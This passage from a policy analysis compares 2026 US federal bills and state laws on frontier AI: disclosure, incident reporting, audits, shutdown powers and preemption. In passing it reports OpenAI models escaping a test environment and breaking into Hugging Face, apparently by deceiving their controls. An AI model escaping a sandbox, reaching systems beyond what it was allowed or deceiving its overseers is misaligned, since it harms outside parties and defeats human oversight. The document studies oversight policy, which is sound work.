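Other bills would help the government or the industry respond to what testing finds. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), a bill from Schiff and Republican colleagues would let developers agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk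 model if they gave written notice first. Such an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law today.

### Disclosure and audit in the June draft

Most of the June draft's duties for frontier developers were compulsory. Section 111 dealt with transparency and incident reports, much as California's and New York's laws do, and section 112 would have CAISI run a system of private auditors, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The draft covered a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue. Such a company would have to:

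- publish a transparency report on each new model by the time it released it;
- report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) within a year, and again every six months. The IVO would judge whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. If an IVO found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

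DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours of its release. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the draft's block on state laws a "non-starter". The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

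### The FRONTIER Act and its three tiers

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

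The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below it. The commerce secretary would appoint a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to receive the reports and write the rules.

**Frontier developers** are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. The count includes computing used to refine the model after its first training run. These companies must publish a transparency report on their website before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, so the public might first see the test results on launch day. A developer that shares a model in confidence for security reasons can send the report to the under secretary first and publish it when the model is released more widely.

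The report must list each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer made under its safety framework, along with the results. But only companies in the higher tiers have to write a framework. A smaller developer without one could apparently comply by publishing the model's release date, languages and intended uses, without any safety results.

Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. An incident can be the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk or loss of control of a model. The July bill added cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The bill does not define "loss of control", so officials or judges would have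 to decide whether a model that escapes a test environment counts.

**Large frontier developers** have both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training but earned only $20 million would stay in the bottom tier. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and they would break the law if they didn't follow it. Once a year they must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have followed the framework. The auditor and the company cannot hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

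Large developers would also have to send the under secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement that names their main owners. This requirement resembles a licence, but the bill only lets the under secretary prescribe the statement's form and gives no grounds for refusing it.

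**Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Another of the bill's sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, described its targets as a "handful of companies". These developers must have a licensed IVO working continuously, with access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO reports to the under secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that response is enough.

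Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with greater expected benefits can therefore pass at a higher level of risk. Two IVOs that agree on a model's risk could still reach opposite verdicts if one expects more benefit from it.

The bill does not itself require companies to follow an IVO's recommendations, but it directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That protection should encourage more firms to become IVOs, but it removes one reason for them to be careful. The threat of losing their licence would have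 to keep them careful instead, since the under secretary must revoke the licence of any IVO that wrongly passed an unsafe model.

### Enforcement and start dates

A developer that broke the disclosure or audit rules could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Justice Department could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. The duty to publish transparency reports would apply from the day the bill became law. Safety frameworks and annual audits would begin a year later. IVO assessments would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on work, which could be much later.

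From the first day, the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model, subject to the time limits and hearing already described. Defying a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by training a copy.

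During the first weeks, the bill would limit developers to constitutional claims in court, because no court could otherwise review a provisional order until the secretary had replaced it with a final one. If the June shutdown of Anthropic's models had rested on a provisional order, it could have ended before a judge could decide whether it was justified. The company could have asked the Commerce Department for a hearing and seen the evidence, which is more than it got, but the same department would have issued the order and decided the appeal.

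The bill authorises no money for this beyond fees to cover the cost of registration. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of the revised bill, which, unlike the July version, would override only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the bill would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A week after publishing the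 summary, Trahan had not released the bill's text, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act would make something close to the executive order's scheme compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer of a covered foundation model would have to give the NSA access before release, along with details of its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

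In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would keep a slow agency from holding up releases, but it would also let unexamined models out when the agency is busiest. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

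Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would put the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over material such as code and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

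Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before release, but, like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would rely on IVOs for the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas and that a law must require every company to have them.

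The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Evaluators would test a model before its release or internal use, and the model would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

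The draft would also let CAISI cap how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the leading bills, but they see the 18-month wait for most of its measures as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

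Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

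The proposals would have applied differently to that break-in. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act comes before release, so it might not have covered a model still in testing. The FRONTIER Act would probably have given OpenAI 72 hours to report what happened, if an escape from a test counts as loss of control. Only the SAFE AI Act would have put government evaluators in OpenAI before it used the model internally.

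Some members want to go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework without bill text, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Sanders's bill would require companies to suspend advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety requirements, and executives who broke its ban on superintelligence could face decades in prison. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would need a legal definition of superintelligence to enforce the ban.

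| Proposal | Who it covers | What developers would owe | Power to halt a model | Penalties, start and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, for comparison | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Nothing; may give the government up to 30 days' access | None in the order | No penalties; signed June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Public report by release; incidents to CAISI in 15 days; framework and six-monthly audits for the largest | A court, at an attorney general's request | Up to $1 million per violation per day; audits within a year; draft, June 2026 |
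| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Public report by release; incidents to Commerce in 72 hours; framework and audits for higher tiers | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order; phased over a year or more; in House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Frontier developers | Wider incident reports; disclosure and audits on self-improving AI | Commerce Department | Summary published November 19, 2026 |
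| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with over $100 million in training costs and $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep a working shutdown; incidents to Homeland Security in 15 days | Homeland Security, after an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order; rules due in 90 days; in House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models | NSA access and test information before release | Release generally depends on following NSA advice, unless the review runs late | Starts through Commerce rules; in House committees |
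| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | No release without compliance | At least $1 million a day; introduced September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Assessment by private verifiers | No release without approval | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Framework, incident reports and government tests before internal or public use | Commerce secretary | Civil penalties; most measures after 18 months; discussion draft |

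### OpenAI's blueprint

AI companies have written their own proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a federal law that would adopt the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override the states. Developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the largest would hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline.

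OpenAI proposed compulsory testing without a government veto. Even without a veto, officials would learn of a dangerous ability before the public got access, and the developer would find it awkward to release the model despite a written warning. The government could also still use other laws against the developer, as it did with Anthropic.

Khan (2026) marked up the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and asked what each part would need to work. Khan mainly objects that the most important duties depend on methods and definitions that don't yet exist. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and the plan would have CAISI develop one later with the companies it measures. The plan also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers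 and liability all rely on the term. Khan cites the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as a warning. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

The release deadline is a related weakness. A model can be released if CAISI runs late, so the strength of the requirement depends on whether CAISI's staff can finish on time. Khan also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, an industry that would have to be created. Because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be quicker and more independent. Supporters of private verifiers reply that the tests do not exist yet, and that this is a reason to license several firms instead of paying one agency to run them.

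Khan considers the disclosure rules the easiest part to put into practice, because developers and states already have templates. But a company would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to redact, and the annual auditor would check only whether the company had followed the framework. Khan wants a law to specify what a report must contain, when it is due, where it goes and who settles disputes over redactions, and to require that a regulator receive an unredacted copy.

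The July FRONTIER Act specifies what a report must contain, ties its due date to a model's release and requires that the under secretary receive an unredacted copy. It lets officials challenge excessive redactions in IVOs' reports and gives the under secretary 30 days to rule. It has no such procedure for the developer's own transparency report, which is the document most readers would use.

Anthropic's position has moved closer to the stricter bills. In 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was new, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to require developers to disclose testing methods and plans for limiting risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In its June 2026 framework, as in its statements after the Fable shutdown, the company accepted a government power to block a model. On November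 30, Amodei also raised the possibility of a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. Anthropic's competitors would have to wait too, so the proposal may hurt the company less than it seems to.

### Prospects

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees will have to start over. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then and says it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He will be better placed after that because he won the House Democrats' fourth-ranking post in November.

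Democrats will control both chambers and so decide which bills get hearings and votes, but they have not settled on an AI bill. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, whether federal rules should displace state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee to handle AI. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues report. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so in line to lead it, published a framework of six principles in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

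Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump then vetoed the bill, Democrats voting together would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

The votes of four Republican senators look attainable. Hawley has sponsored a stricter bill than most Democrats have, and House Republicans have put their names to the FRONTIER, SAFE AI, Kill Switch and American AI Security proposals. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, also joined Public Citizen and Common Cause in a letter asking Senate leaders for government-set safety standards, compulsory independent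 audits and a federal minimum that state laws could exceed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

The votes to override a veto are much harder to find, and Trump's administration has opposed even a disclosure law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter concerned a state law, and an administration that dislikes having different rules in each state might accept the same duties in a federal law. But Democrats now want to leave stricter state laws in place, which would deny the White House what it most wanted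 from a deal.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. None of those items concerns safety tests on frontier models, so Democrats would have to add the disclosure rules to a bill built around them, and Trump would have to tolerate the addition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents seldom veto. Members of both parties were already trying this in late 2026 with limits on chip sales to China.

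## What must developers already disclose, and should federal law displace state rules?

Any federal disclosure duty would apply to companies that already have one. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers that sell models in Europe have further duties there. Congress has to decide what a federal law should add to these rules and whether it should displace the state laws.

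### Who the state laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any computing used to refine it later. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

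New York started out stricter. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

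All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision. That last condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directed a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because the gang was supervising the model. Order 14409 focuses on models that would be useful to such a gang. Developers test for that danger anyway, but the state laws may not require them to publish what they find.

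### What a developer must publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that addresses ten matters (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company must explain how it decides that a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from theft and responds to incidents. One item covers internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

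The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten matters but requires developers to describe them "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. Illinois copied California's wording but delayed the framework duty until January 1, 2028.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. A smaller developer need only give contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps it took to follow its framework. The summaries cover the assessments that the company's own framework requires, so a company whose framework requires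 few tests has little to summarise. A system card containing the required information is enough.

Under all three state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A restricted launch to companies that use the model to defend their networks would probably count. If a developer follows the order's scheme and gives trusted partners early access, the state laws may require a public report on the day those partners receive the model, possibly weeks before the general release. The developer can redact details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years. The July FRONTIER Act would let such a developer publish its report later, so overriding the state laws could delay some disclosure.

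Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while New York must agree to a change. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so the public may never learn that a company is using a dangerous model internally.

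### Incidents, audits and fines

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied the weights of a leading model, the developer might not have to tell any of the three states. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model's deception if it materially increases that risk, except in tests designed to provoke deception.

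Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company may stop it from copying them or taking notes. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, list any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy, so they would have to rely on the auditor for anything the company had blacked out.

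SB 53's penalty clause, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million. A company can incur a fine for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under these clauses if it doesn't.

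| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state |
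| Critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law is the easiest to strengthen without new legislation. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting in January 2027.

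### The European model report

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the model, its expected behaviour, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any available reports from independent evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, which none of the three state laws requires. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. A company that has written a European report has therefore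 already done most of the work that a federal duty to report to the government would involve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

### How developers have complied

California's law, SB 53, is the only one of the three with a record. When legislators passed it, they noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or inconsistently. The law made publishing a framework mandatory but set no standard for its quality. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

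xAI's thin framework shows how little that can require, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more. New York's rulemaking power might help in theory. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could use it as rigorously against Californian software companies as the federal Commerce Department could. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a broader criticism, that the law gets developers to disclose their intentions but does not verify what they do.

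The law may even reward vagueness. A company can face a fine for breaking its own framework, so each specific promise creates another way to break the law. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take only "appropriate" precautions.

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research if the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that risk level, but the group found no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating alone did not trigger the requirement. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning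 in the safety report it published with the model.

Under SB 53, a company can write a rule, apply it and then explain what the rule meant. The law also excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court over the alleged violation, because only the attorney general can sue for a fine. But because OpenAI had published its framework and report, the group could compare them, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public.

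OpenAI might not have had to report July's Hugging Face break-in under SB 53, because the law covers most losses of control only if they cause death or injury, and none was reported. California could have argued that the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, and that a test of hacking skill was not designed to provoke deception. It would still have had to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. The reporting deadline also depends on the company's monitoring, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week.

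State attorneys general turned to other laws. On August 4, a coalition of them accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a law like SB 53. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

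### The case for one rulebook

The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state rules on AI. It can set a ceiling, which blocks stricter state laws, or a floor, which blocks only weaker ones.

Technology companies have long wanted a federal limit on AI regulation that state rules cannot exceed. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. A company that operates nationwide must follow every one of those laws that applies to it and cannot easily offer a different model in each state. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One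 AI Rulebook* (2026).

About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the government would collect only if preemption led businesses to adopt AI faster and adoption made them more productive. CCIA assumed both. If state laws slow adoption less than Wagener supposed, most of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in deciding whether Congress should displace three laws that apply to a few very large developers.

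Lawyers disagree about whether those three laws amount to a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because their laws are so similar and developers operate in all of them.

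The texts mostly support the second view. No state forbids anything that another requires, so a company can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty: a detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit. New York's amendments also brought its law closer to California's, which suggests that states have some interest in matching one another. But a developer would still have to report one incident to several authorities, and three attorneys general could interpret the same words differently. A fourth state could also pass a law that conflicts with the others. The industry's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction than as a description of the current rules for frontier developers.

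A national standard set by three states is also less democratic, since people elsewhere could not vote for the legislators who wrote it. California and Illinois apparently saw the value of a single set of rules within their own borders, because both laws stop cities from regulating frontier developers.

### The case for the states

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling to because many of them were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported. States have passed three such laws and Congress has passed none, though Bullock found that the June federal draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

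Bullock mainly worries that a federal ceiling would block future state laws. He sees the three state acts as a foundation for stronger ones, and expects states to pass laws in the next few years that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. If Congress blocked those laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be stuck with rules written for weaker models.

Bullock nevertheless wants a federal law, partly so that the federal government starts building its expertise before it needs to regulate AI more heavily. He thinks it would be sensible to displace only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, in return for stronger federal rules on the same subjects. He expects many opponents of preemption would accept that trade.

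State laws already provide a partial way to avoid duplicate requirements. California's emergency office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers that follow the federal rule then comply with the state one. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits. The Illinois clause is also broader, because following the federal system could satisfy the whole act. Congress could therefore spare companies much of the duplication without preempting state law if it passed a law that the states judged strict enough.

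### From a ten-year ban to a floor

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Congress passed no federal rules in its place.

Trump then tried to act alone by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied states with "onerous" AI laws some leftover money from a federal broadband programme. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

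The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed federal duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum considered this much narrower than the 2025 ban because it spared laws of general application and laws on how companies offer or use AI after release. But many state laws do not separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law might survive if it covered how companies offer chatbots to the public, but be blocked if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

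Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does rather than how it is labelled. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. On that reading, the freeze would have blocked far more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules on chatbots and children. The federal draft contained no equivalent protections.

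In July the sponsors narrowed Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act so that it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This is close to Bullock's trade, since the bill imposes federal duties in all three areas. Trahan's November revision turned the clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed.

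A federal floor would still leave disputes over which state laws are stricter. Under the July bill's thresholds, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would fall in the bottom federal tier and not need a framework. All three states would treat it as a large developer and require one. Those state requirements are plainly stricter and would remain in force. But a state law might be stricter on deadlines and looser on audits, and judges would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

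A federal floor removes little of the burden the industry complains about, because companies would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state law. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, even before she dropped the ceiling.

### Why it takes an act of Congress

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In *Medellin v. Texas*, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum that would have overridden Texas's limits on criminal appeals, because no statute gave the president that power. Trump's December order therefore relies on lawsuits and withholding grants. Withholding a grant may persuade a state to change its law, but the law stays in force until the state does so. In court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has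 not passed a statute on frontier AI.

In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to another California pork law, a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens. Farmers in other states had to change their practices to sell there, but that alone did not make the ban unconstitutional. By contrast, the law in the 2012 case failed because Congress had barred states from regulating the subject. A developer outside California that objects to SB 53 is in the same position as the farmers, unless it can show that the law violates a constitutional right such as free speech.

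Courts also cannot write replacement rules. If the Justice Department won every case, there would be no state rules and no federal ones, as under the 2025 ban. Only Congress can remove a state duty and put a federal one in its place, and it also controls which happens first.

### The gap between state and federal duties

If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027 and it displaced state laws the same day, developers would have to publish federal transparency reports immediately, but the federal requirements for safety frameworks and audits would not start until July 2028. For a year, no American law would require a developer to have a safety framework or follow its existing one. Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin. The new transparency reports would also be weaker, because the bill requires developers to list the assessments they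 made under their frameworks, which they would not yet be required to have.

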